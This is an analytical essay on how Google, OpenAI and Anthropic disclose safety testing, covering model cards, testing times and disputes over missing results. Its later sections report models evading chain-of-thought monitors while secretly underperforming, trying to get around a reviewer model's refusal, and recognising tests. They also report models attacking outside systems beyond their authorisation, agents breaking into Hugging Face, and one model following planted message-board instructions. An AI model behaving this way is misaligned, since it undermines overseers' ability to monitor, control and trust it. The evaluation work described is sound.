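A model can also keep the "experimental" label permanently. Google's index of model cards has entries for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite but none for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and Google says in a footnote that it released that model "as an experimental model only". Bankston raised a related worry that if Google reports once per family, it might stop publishing separate results for versions it fine-tunes for coding or cybersecurity. A fine-tuned model can behave very differently from the model it came from.

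### What accompanied Gemini 3 Pro

Google released its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025 with a model card and a separate safety report, without repeating the earlier delay. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that it gives more essential information than earlier cards, including more about training data and intended uses.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) assesses the model against the company's safety framework. It covers CBRN, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, and takes a more exploratory approach to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Google also uses an "alert threshold" to detect when a model is getting close to a critical capability level.

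In cybersecurity, Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. The main published figure was its score of 11 out of 12 on a set of hacking challenges. Google also ran a newer set that was important to its conclusion, but gave no quantitative results for it. It reported the manipulation results as ratios without the underlying rates, and gave few details of its new CBRN tests. One section of the report covers whether people can read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering.

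Google didn't name the outside organisations that had tested Gemini 3 Pro. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's review, on his blog thezvi, suggested that known testers could confirm the basic facts at launch, including that they had no overwhelming objection to the release, and publish more careful reports later. This would have added very little to Google's work before the launch.

### The dispute over the missing results

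Mowshowitz, a widely read writer on AI safety, thought Google was making inconvenient information hard to find. In a June 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin put Mowshowitz's main criticisms to Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They had recorded the conversation months earlier, when Gemini 3 Pro was still fairly new, and Shah said he was speaking for himself, not the company.

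Google used odds ratios to compare how persuasive two Gemini models were, and Mowshowitz objected that readers couldn't tell how persuasive either one was. The odds of changing someone's mind are the probability of succeeding divided by the probability of failing, and an odds ratio divides one model's odds by another's. If a new model has twice the odds of the old one, its success rate might have risen from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, or from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent. The odds ratio is two in both cases, but a model that succeeded 67 per cent of the time would be much more worrying than one that succeeded 2 per cent of the time.

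Shah replied that another team had done this work and had probably chosen the graph it thought most important, without considering how outsiders would scrutinize it. He was confident that the team wasn't hiding anything and expected a paper in 2026. A paper on harmful manipulation did come out, and *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) lists it among the research behind the Gemini 3 Pro report. That makes it more plausible that the team wasn't hiding anything. But adding the underlying rates to the report would have taken only a line or two, so the lack of time to write a paper doesn't explain why they were missing.

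Mowshowitz read the report as treating the model's habit of "hacking" cyber tests as a reason for less concern. Shah's answer is convincing. Gemini had found an easier route through a complicated practice environment, one that Shah said he would have considered the natural way to do the task. Google counted this among the 11 successes out of 12 after experts judged that the model could probably have managed the harder route too. Otherwise, Shah said, Google would probably have dropped the challenge from the count. If only one challenge was affected, dropping it would have changed the score from 11 out of 12 to 10 out of 11, which makes almost no difference.

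Shah conceded that Google had relied on a second cyber test whose results it didn't publish. He said the test was robust enough to show that Gemini 3 Pro was below the critical level, but it was still under construction, and Google expected to add challenges and make other changes. If Google had published a score, he said, the next report would have needed a whole section explaining why the new results weren't comparable.

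Wiblin suggested that a cynic would find it convenient for a test to be good enough to clear a model but not good enough to publish. Shah said that satisfying such a critic would take at least the detail and rigour of an academic paper, and sometimes more. Readers need less than that. A developer that relies on a provisional result to release a model can publish the result and label it provisional. Google could have given the number of challenges, the number of successes and a warning that the test would change. Outsiders still couldn't have checked the work independently, but they could have seen whether the model had failed every challenge or had come close to the threshold.

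**Moving standards.** Mowshowitz also suspected that whenever a model approached a threshold, Google raised the standard for concern so that the newest model was always acceptable. Shah said that between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, Google had greatly improved its CBRN tests and its account of how an attacker might use a model. Developers learn where the dangers are by seeing what each new model can do. Shah admitted that, from outside, this is "not that easily distinguishable" from moving the goalposts.

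Google could make it easier to tell whether Mowshowitz's suspicion or Shah's explanation is right by running the old test on the new model and the new test on the old model. If Gemini 3 had crossed the old warning line, readers would know that the change of test affected the conclusion, and Google could explain why the old line was wrong. Without these comparisons, both accounts remain unproven.

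### What a safety report is for

Shah and Mowshowitz have these disputes because they want different things from the report. Shah said its main purpose is to record that Google has formally determined the model is safe to release. He also sees it as a way for Google to send messages to the rest of the field, which is why he wanted the section on readable reasoning. He doesn't think it needs to let outsiders check Google's work.

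A formal record has some value because the public can hold the company to it. But how much it should reassure readers depends on who makes the decision. Shah said his team's role is advisory. It can take objections to a release to more senior managers, but people such as Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, make the final decision. A reader who sees only that decision can't tell whether the safety team agreed with it.

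Wiblin argued that people outside the company want the report so that, if a model were becoming dangerous, Google would have to publish results that revealed it, even if it preferred not to. Shah doubted that scores could reveal this. He asked what it means to know that a model solved 10 of 12 hacking challenges, and said that an auditor who can see the test questions and how Google graded the answers is far better placed to judge.

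He is right that a bare score means little, but that is also a reason to publish the number with a human baseline and a description of the test's difficulty. Reed and colleagues could compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with human experts only because Google had published its figures.

Shah's case for auditors is stronger than his case against published detail. Auditors can examine material that would be dangerous or commercially harmful to publish. They can also spend months learning how a company works, and they don't have the same incentives as its staff. But auditors need access, and Google gave AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the release. It also didn't name the Gemini 3 testers. Shah was wary of firmly promising to give outsiders information, since many evaluators have weaker security than Google and the details of CBRN tests could be dangerous. His worry is fair, but it leaves the public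 relying on auditors whose access is up to the company.

As an alternative, he praised AI Lab Watch, a scorecard run by Zach Stein-Perlman, because Stein-Perlman reads companies' documents so closely, including their model cards and frontier safety reports. The scorecard couldn't assess companies as thoroughly if they disclosed less in these documents.

Shah prefers to put detail in research papers, and Google DeepMind has published several on its evaluations, including its tests of stealth and of situational awareness, which is a model's understanding of its own circumstances. Wiblin pointed out that people read the card at launch and don't read the papers. Shah answered that a test is good enough to inform a decision long before it is stable and documented well enough for a paper. Google can't write about every new test in that much detail before a launch.

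This is the best part of his defence. A paper can describe a method properly and let other laboratories build on it, and Shah said that people who design evaluations find the papers useful. He also said that when he asked policy specialists what they had used Google's reports for, they sometimes told him that the details of how Google tested for a risk were valuable, but they usually hadn't heard of the paper that gave more of them. Shah concluded that they needed the details less than they claimed. It seems at least as likely that they didn't know where to look. A general paper on a method also cannot replace the results for a particular model, which customers and regulators need while that model is in use.

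Wiblin's last major argument was that Google's openness now, when being open is fairly easy, is one of the few clues to how it will act when it has a truly dangerous model. Shah objected to requests for companies to "pay costs" to show loyalty to people worried about extinction from AI, because a company could boast of spending 1,000 hours on a safety review when contractors had done most of the work and nobody had used their findings. He wanted people to judge companies by whether they run tests for serious misuse, report the results to governments, plan for future risks and research how to handle them.

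Shah's example describes a real problem, because time his team spends on a document that changes nothing is time not spent on better tests or safeguards. Judging reports by their length encourages this waste. But Google already had the results Mowshowitz asked for, so publishing them would have taken little work. They also bear directly on the first item in Shah's own list, because outsiders can't judge how well Google tests for misuse without seeing the results. Wiblin's argument has a limit too, since a company that publishes a frank report while its models are fairly safe could still become secretive later.

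Shah also said he finds Google's public statements easier to trust than those of Anthropic or OpenAI, because Google is so cautious about making promises. Its first safety framework didn't use the word "commit" at all. Critics called the framework weak, but he thought it gave a truer picture of what Google would do. The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro counts against his argument, because Google had made public promises about reporting and then relied on a narrow reading of them.

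### Launch dates and the safety buffer

In the same interview, Shah said that companies want to release a finished model as soon as they can, so there is pressure to make any test required before launch fast. He said his team can push for more time, but only up to a point, and that Google "probably could do better" at its evaluations with more time.

Shah's solution is to separate some of the testing from the launch. Google sets its warning levels below the point at which it thinks a model would be dangerous. If an earlier model, or a test a month before, came out below the warning level, and progress since then has been gradual, Google can infer that the new model is still below the point of danger without repeating every dangerous-capability test on the final version. Shah made an exception for a model's tendency to behave badly, because small changes in training can affect it a good deal.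 Google tests for problems such as encouraging violence before every launch, and he said it won't release a model if the results are bad enough.

The approach could produce better evidence than a rushed week of tests on the final checkpoint, but it requires a more detailed written record. To judge whether the buffer is big enough, a reader has to know which model Google tested, when, how far the result fell below the warning level, and how much more capable the new model is. The published score of 11 out of 12 leaves that test little room to measure a successor, so the harder test matters more, and Google didn't publish the harder test's results.

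### From the Flash cards to Gemini 4 Argon

The buffer may explain why Google's next models came with much shorter documents. Google updated Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. The card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, refers readers to another web page for its benchmark methods. It also has a short passage on cyber risk, copied by ConductAtlas, a site that monitors changes to companies' documents. Google ran additional cyber tests because Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold. It found that the new model was more capable and had also reached the alert threshold, but was still below the critical level. The passage doesn't include the test scores.

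Google then released four models in its faster and cheaper Flash line. Someone who looked for a Gemini 3.5 Flash card in July 2026 reported finding none, but Google's index has an entry for it dated May. The index shows the date of each card's latest version, so a card may have first appeared earlier.

| Model | Card date in Google's index | Separate safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Yes, 26 pages |
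| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | Apparently none |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | Apparently none |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | Apparently none |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | Apparently none |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | Apparently none |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | Yes, 217 pages |

The entries marked "apparently none" are less certain than the others. Google DeepMind's frontier safety web page offers full results in separate reports and summaries in the model cards, and it lists one report, for Gemini 3 Pro. Google does not seem to have published an equivalent for the models in between. Some of the cards also depend on one another. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash for more on the model's limitations or acceptable uses. The same card mentions that Google had recently strengthened its safeguards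 against severe risks.

Short cards for small updates are reasonable, as long as each one makes clear which earlier tests still apply. But from February until the autumn, the only new general-purpose Gemini models that customers received were Flash models. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reported that Google had planned a Gemini 3.5 Pro but moved on to Gemini 4 instead.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's new flagship model on 30 September. Google first gave access to vetted cyber defenders because the model was so good at finding software flaws. Google was also taking part in a voluntary US government process for access before wider release, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. The model card is dated 13 October, the same day that *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's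 approach to the model's safety. Some defenders may therefore have used Argon for up to two weeks before Google published the card. This would not be a late report under the British lawmakers' proposed definition, since the public could not yet use the model. Such restricted access is a much better example of a preview than Gemini 2.5 Pro was.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than eight times as long as the one for Gemini 3 Pro. Its chapters on CBRN, cybersecurity and manipulation take up 34 pages, more than the entire earlier report, and each has a section on independent external testing. Manipulation, for which Google had previously given only odds ratios, takes up 15 pages. The report also has sections on elicitation, on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms, and on the assumptions behind Google's assessment of the risk of losing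 control of its models.

The findings are also less reassuring. Mowshowitz recounts in his review *Gemini 4 Argon*, on thezvi, that Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching critical levels for cyberattacks and for biological weapons. Google also could not rule out that Argon was approaching a lower "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness, at which a model might undermine human oversight. In other tests, Argon could often evade a monitor reading its chain of thought when it had a reason to, although doing so made it worse at hard tasks. Google was candid in publishing these results, since they give critics more to use against the company than anything in the Gemini 3 Pro report.

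Google said it had expanded its reporting because managing the risks of rapidly improving models "requires greater transparency and accountability to the public". This is closer to Wiblin's view of what the document is for than to the formal record Shah had described. Shah was giving his own view, so Google hasn't necessarily reversed its policy. The expanded reporting does weaken his practical objection, because Google published a good deal of detail within two weeks of announcing the model. However, Google had a long time to prepare since its last flagship, and it was releasing Argon in stages. A company that launches a new flagship to everyone on a fixed date would find it harder to publish as much so quickly.

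Mowshowitz welcomed the longer report but found it frustrating because he often had no way to interpret the scores and Google described its safeguards vaguely. He also noticed that Google sometimes compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and concluded that it had picked whichever comparison Argon would win. The clearest case was sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. If he is right, Google could fix this by reporting results for all three models on every test.

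A harder problem is that Google now bases more of its conclusions on "holistic" assessments, in which experts weigh many tests and other evidence together. For instance, it found that AI was automating parts of its own research but not significantly speeding up the whole process. A single test could hardly settle that question, so it makes sense to rely on judgement. Mowshowitz thinks such assessments work when a company has a strong safety culture and fail completely when its leaders only want to appear safe. Shah's argument for outside auditors is strongest for this kind of conclusion, because even someone who reads all 217 pages can't tell what evidence the experts set aside or whether any of them disagreed.

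## OpenAI: shorter testing, missing cards, and the delayed release of GPT-6 Astra

Critics of OpenAI have more often asked how much testing it did, whereas Google's critics mostly wanted results that the company had but didn't publish. Developers rarely state how many days their testers had, so the early evidence comes from people who spoke to newspapers anonymously.

### How long the testers had

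Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that some of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to speed through a new testing protocol for catastrophic risks, because the company's leaders had set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o (GPT-4 Omni). The Post's July 2024 story, as carried by the Sun Journal, also said that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, the Post put the testing time at one week and quoted an anonymous source who said "We basically failed at the process".

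Windows Central reported that an OpenAI spokesman admitted the launch had been stressful for the safety team but said the company hadn't cut corners. Both accounts could be true. A team can get through every test on its list in a week if it works long hours and spends little time on elicitation, and neither side gave enough detail to show whether that happened. The party is weaker evidence than it looks, since companies often plan events before they have all the facts, but it does suggest that anyone who found a problem late would have had to persuade the leadership to call off a launch the whole company was expecting.

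The White House responded that President Biden expected companies to meet their voluntary commitments on independent testing and transparency, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch*. But those commitments set no minimum testing time, so a one-week test didn't break them.

In April 2025, eight people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models, with fewer resources than before (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that a current tester called this "reckless". Some researchers inside the company also said that it no longer tested rigorously for risks such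 as help with biological weapons.

The comparison with GPT-4 is imperfect, because the six months covered all of OpenAI's safety work on that model, and testers of the launch version were also rushed. But GPT-4's testers had months with earlier versions to learn where the model's dangers lay, and the Financial Times' sources said later testers lacked that time. Automation can replace some of it, because a company can quickly rerun an existing set of questions on a new model. It helps less when an outside expert is looking for a problem that nobody has thought of yet.

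By 2026 OpenAI was publishing some of this information itself. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers OpenAI's current flagship, states that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test the model. For two of those days Apollo had fast access to a version whose chain of thought it could read. AISI, the UK government's testing body, also had limited time, though the card doesn't give the number of days.

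| Model | Reported time | Who reported it | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Six months of safety work | OpenAI | Its own figure |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week for the catastrophic-risk tests | Anonymous sources, to the Washington Post | Stressful for the team, but no corners cut |
| Models around April 2025 | Days, sometimes less than a week | Eight people, to the Financial Times | A spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's updated safety framework |
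| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Three days for Apollo | OpenAI, in the card | Its own figure |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | "Limited" time for AISI | OpenAI, in the card | Its own description |

The figures measure different things, so they don't show a trend. The entries for Astra are the most useful because readers can check the effects of short testing. AISI couldn't finish its tests of how easily a monitor could follow Astra during long tasks. Apollo gave the short testing period as one of two reasons why the low rates of misbehaviour it found in Astra were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

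### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

A company can also save time by not writing a card. OpenAI released the GPT-4.1 family in April 2025, promising better coding and instruction-following, but published no safety report with it, although it had published reports for earlier fine-tuned models, according to CyberScoop. SplxAI, a red-teaming company, ran its own tests and found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse.

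Like Google's odds ratios, that ratio doesn't show how often either model failed. SplxAI also sells red teaming, so it has a commercial interest in finding that models need it. OpenAI could have answered with its own results, but without a system card, customers had no official figures to compare with SplxAI's.

Whether OpenAI had committed to publishing a system card for GPT-4.1 depends on what counts as a frontier model. Under the White House commitments, GPT-4.1 probably qualifies if the "current" frontier means that of July 2023, when GPT-4 was one of the leading models. It doesn't qualify if "current" means at the time of release, because OpenAI released the more capable o3 in the same month and published a report for that model. The slightly wider Seoul definition gives much the same result. Under both definitions, the developer decides whether its model qualifies, and it does so when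 preparing a card would take up staff time.

The word "new" is similarly open to interpretation. A company can present a release as an update, a cheaper version or a product built on an existing model, and the public may not be able to tell how much has changed.

Exempting weaker models from some tests can be reasonable. If a company's best model can't give serious help with a biological weapon, a weaker model probably can't either. OpenAI used this argument in September 2026 for GPT-6 Luna, a small and fast model. It didn't run its most demanding biology tests on Luna because Luna had scored below the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every test at the level below. OpenAI published both its reasoning and the scores.

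The argument doesn't extend to how a model behaves, because a less capable model can be worse at refusing or at keeping to its instructions. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model doing an unrelated task came across a simulated message board that urged it to do things such as disclose private information. Astra never complied. GPT-6 Sol, the cheaper model in the same family, complied in 11 per cent of the samples where it found the board, so a customer couldn't have relied on Astra's results when choosing Sol.

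OpenAI reported on Sol and Luna in an appendix to Astra's card, which is a low-effort solution to the problem that GPT-4.1 raised. It did something similar in August 2025, when it covered the whole GPT-5 family in one document and put results for the smaller models, including the successor to GPT-4.1-nano, in an appendix. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI also added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Dots are a new product built on an existing model, so a rule that required cards only for new models would not have covered them.

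### The clause about rivals

OpenAI updated its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, the same month it released GPT-4.1. The update included a clause that allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires of its own models in an area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities in that area without comparable safeguards.

To use the clause, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival's release has changed the risks. It must also judge that weakening its own requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

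The idea behind the clause is that strict safeguards on one model achieve less when an attacker can use another. If a competitor's model already gives novices detailed help with a weapon, blocking the same help in ChatGPT mostly sends them to that model. The condition on overall risk is a problem because every company that follows a careless rival can argue that it adds only a little to an existing danger, and several small additions could amount to a large one. A second model also gives attackers another system to try when the first refuses or its owner bans them.

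The public acknowledgement is the condition that matters most to readers of system cards. A card compares a model with the framework's requirements, so if OpenAI relaxed a requirement, a model with weaker safeguards could still pass. Unless the card clearly noted the change, readers would see only that the model had passed.

### Cards that report what changed

OpenAI now publishes cards often. Free Systems lists nine OpenAI models between April 2025 and September 2026, about one every two months. Five came out in the six months from November 2025 to April 2026. No team could run a new six-month testing programme for each model, and most of the cards build on the previous one.

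OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published on 5 March, is a typical example. OpenAI says at the start that its approach to safety is similar to the one it used for earlier models in the series. The main change is that GPT-5.4 Thinking was its first general-purpose model with safeguards for "High" capability in cybersecurity. Those safeguards built on OpenAI's work for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose release led to a dispute over whether the company had followed its framework. The card mostly compares the model with GPT-5.2 Thinking, because there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking.

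This format helps customers who know the earlier model find out quickly what is different. Running the same tests on both models, with the same scoring, is also a better way to see whether the new one has got worse at something than looking at a single score. And a team that already has most of the text can publish on launch day.

But comparing each model with the previous one can hide a slow decline. Suppose a model handles 95 per cent of risky requests safely, and each of the next five models does one percentage point worse than the last. The developer might reasonably describe each drop as too small to be statistically significant. After five releases, the rate would have fallen to 90 per cent and the number of unsafe answers would have doubled, without any card mentioning a serious problem.

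A reader could guard against this by comparing scores across several cards, but OpenAI keeps changing its tests. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI explained that it had switched to harder cases taken from real conversations because its older tests had become "relatively saturated", meaning that models did so well on them that the scores no longer distinguished between them. That was a good reason to change, but it makes scores harder to compare across cards. In the Astra card, OpenAI tells readers they generally shouldn't compare its latest results directly with scores from earlier cards.

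The Astra card shows how much revising a test can change its results. In one test, a second model acting as a safety reviewer refuses an action, and the test records whether the first model tries to get around the refusal. OpenAI first reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5 per cent of attempts. Less than three weeks later, after OpenAI updated the test, the figure for the same model was 7.3 per cent. Keeping one old model and a fixed set of old tests in every card would let readers see the effect of a revision and any long-term drift.

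Critics pointed out that the GPT-5.4 card didn't cover GPT-5.4 Pro. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI described GPT-5 Pro as the thinking model with a setting that uses extra computing power in parallel. If GPT-5.4 Pro works the same way, tests of the standard version could underestimate what customers can get from the model. This would be another case of the elicitation problem, with OpenAI selling the better elicitation as a product.

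### A month of warnings before Astra

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned of a possible danger before it released the model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says the company had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The evidence came from internal tests over the previous few days and from expert assessments. Critical is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, and no OpenAI model had reached it.

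OpenAI expanded its testing, paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework required this because a Critical model needs safeguards even when only OpenAI's own staff use it. OpenAI later explained in the card that each workload stayed paused until it met the requirements. It also introduced alignment tests that a model had to pass before internal use, and a period of restricted deployment before staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent.

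OpenAI was also under more pressure because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. Fortune (2026) reported that outside experts then questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal use. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave the incident and the early evidence about Astra as its reasons for strengthening safeguards at every stage of training.

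On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation. It limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers at first and promised more details in the card at launch. It would not give a date for the general release, and it warned that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI released the model and its card together two days later.

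OpenAI released Astra twenty-seven days after the first warning. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of that was delay, because the company hadn't announced an earlier date. But it accepted drawbacks that its customers would notice, and it published an unfavourable finding within a day of reaching it. That is much better than Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Apollo still got only three days with Astra, so the slower schedule didn't give every outside evaluator much time to test the model.

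### What the Astra card contains

The card is roughly as long as the one for GPT-5.6. It differs from OpenAI's older cards mainly in how useful its results are to readers.

**Cybersecurity.** A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI's experts gave Astra an objective and standard tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. It found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and a widely used operating system, and turned them into working attacks within two days. OpenAI withheld the products' names and the technical details while their makers fixed the flaws.

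Irregular, a security company that tested Astra independently, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges based on real products, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not successfully attack a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. These failures could be evidence that Astra falls short of the Critical definition. Differences in elicitation may explain the gap between Irregular's results and OpenAI's, since OpenAI ran Astra at its highest effort setting with up to 64 subagents, and the card doesn't say whether Irregular did the same. OpenAI chose the more cautious classification and published the evidence against it, so outsiders can judge the decision.

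Astra got 100 per cent on a public test that uses known flaws, but OpenAI openly warned that the model might have seen some of them in training. The company therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

OpenAI tested Astra on virology in the harder format that SecureBio prefers, not the easier one it had used for o3. Astra scored 56 per cent, and OpenAI reported a human expert average of 22 per cent for comparison. SecureBio also ran the test and got 58 per cent for Astra, so the main result doesn't rely only on OpenAI's testing, although the two organisations treated refusals differently.

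How a developer counts refusals can decide whether a model crosses a warning line. On a separate test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63 per cent of questions correctly, well below OpenAI's line of 80 per cent, but it declined to answer many of the others. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, to get the highest score the model might have been capable of, the score was 90 per cent. OpenAI published both figures and used the higher one. If it had published only the first, Astra would have looked safer just because it refused so many questions.

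OpenAI classed Astra as High for biological and chemical risk because Astra crossed the warning line on three of four tests at that level. It did not cross the line on any of the four tests for Critical. Three of the Critical tests were new, and OpenAI admitted that their thresholds had been difficult to set. It based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and called them preliminary.

Replacing tests just as a model approaches a threshold invites the suspicion that Mowshowitz had about Google. OpenAI dealt with that suspicion better, by running two of the retiring tests one last time and reporting GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on new ones. It said it had begun replacing the old tests before it started testing Astra, and it explained what was wrong with them. In one, the model had to find the only working protein among five candidates without being told that there was only one, but the name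 of a setting in the test revealed this to some versions of the model. Astra scored zero. Picking one candidate at random would be right about 20 per cent of the time, so the zero can hardly reflect Astra's skill in biology.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

The card's most unfavourable finding is that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI uses other models to check Astra's chain of thought and actions for signs of misbehaviour, but Astra writes shorter reasoning that gives these monitors less information, and sometimes it writes almost none.

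Astra can also do more without writing out its reasoning. AISI estimated that Astra, working in this way, could solve mathematics problems rated at about 31 minutes on AISI's scale of task length half the time, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its written reasoning, too. It followed OpenAI's instructions about the form or content of that reasoning in 61 per cent of cases, against 16 per cent for Sol at similar lengths.

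OpenAI then asked both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that could read only the reasoning caught nearly every case with Sol and fewer than 11 per cent with Astra. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model secretly tried to underperform. This matters for the biology results because OpenAI's case that Astra is below Critical depends on low scores. Astra hid its ability when OpenAI told it to, which is very different from doing so unprompted. Still, a low score is weaker evidence than it was when monitors could read a model's reasoning more easily.

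Other results were better. In several tests, monitors given Astra's actions as well as its reasoning caught almost all the attempted sabotage, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. OpenAI justified the release mainly by arguing that Astra is better behaved than its predecessor, Sol, so monitors should have less to catch. In a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

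Some of the fall in flags could come from misbehaviour that was harder to see, because the monitor reads the chain of thought and Astra's reveals less. That probably matters less for serious cases such as deleting files, which show up in a model's actions. Awareness of testing is a harder problem. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. OpenAI removed the tasks where either model showed such signs and still found 57 per cent fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol. But this check also relies on the written reasoning, and a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

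Apollo found signs of awareness in 41 per cent of its samples at one effort setting and 51 per cent at the highest. That was its other reason for giving little weight to the low rates of misbehaviour it found.

AISI's results show why outside tests are worth having. In OpenAI's own test, Astra never attacked a system it had been told to leave alone or that was clearly outside its task. AISI gave it difficult simulated security challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software projects or took similar malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs, about 12 per cent. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. The simulation put no real system at risk, but Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, so AISI couldn't say how it would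 act in a real one.

OpenAI gave readers the material to argue against its decision by publishing all this, which the GPT-4 card did in only a few places. But some important information is missing. OpenAI doesn't name the four private organisations that tried to break Astra's safeguards. It says it will not accept a further loss of monitorability beyond "a limit", but doesn't state the limit, so outsiders couldn't tell if a later model had passed it. It also doesn't say whether anyone on the internal safety group disagreed with the release.

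### Corrections after launch, and a model without a card

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarizes the system card in seven points for people who will not read all of it. The fifth point, on the loss of monitorability, is the longest. Most of the others describe ways Astra is safer than its predecessor.

OpenAI has also kept a dated log of changes to the full card. Six days after launch, it added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't prove the model is reliable outside them. It later corrected Astra's scores on a health test because it had set the test up wrongly. A public log is much better than silent editing, and it lets a company publish on time without pretending that every figure is final. But customers who read the card on launch day made their decisions without that warning. The full card's summary now directs readers to the limits of the alignment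 results. The separate overview makes the same claim of better alignment but doesn't mention those limits.

Later in September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised. The decision is some of the best evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a launch. It also shows a limit of system cards as disclosure. Developers write them when they release a model, so shelving a model removes the usual occasion for publishing its test results. OpenAI could still publish them, as it did with its first warning about Astra in August.

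## Anthropic: what three hundred pages contain, and whether they support the conclusion

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release generally. Anthropic said this was because of the model's large jump in capabilities, and offered it only to selected companies for defensive security work. The card was 244 pages long, according to Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026). Two months later Anthropic released a successor for general use, Claude Fable 5, with a 319-page card.

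### Which parts grew

Anthropic's reporting was already fairly detailed in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, but its policy didn't require it to repeat the dangerous-capability tests for every new model. According to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, it had to repeat them only if a model was "notably more capable", which meant a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so Anthropic voluntarily ran a set of automated tests.

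The Opus 4.5 card was 150 pages long in November 2025, as dave.engineer (2025) noted in *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card*. The next one, for Opus 4.6, passed 210 pages in February 2026. The contents pages of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for each of Opus 4.6, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 show what the pages cover.

| Pages on | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Fable 5, June 2026 | Fable 5.1, September 2026 |
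|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 68 | 119 | 49 |
| Model welfare | 8 | 34 | 27 |
| Dangerous capabilities, including cyber | 38 | 54 | 45 |
| General capabilities | 30 | 56 | 40 |

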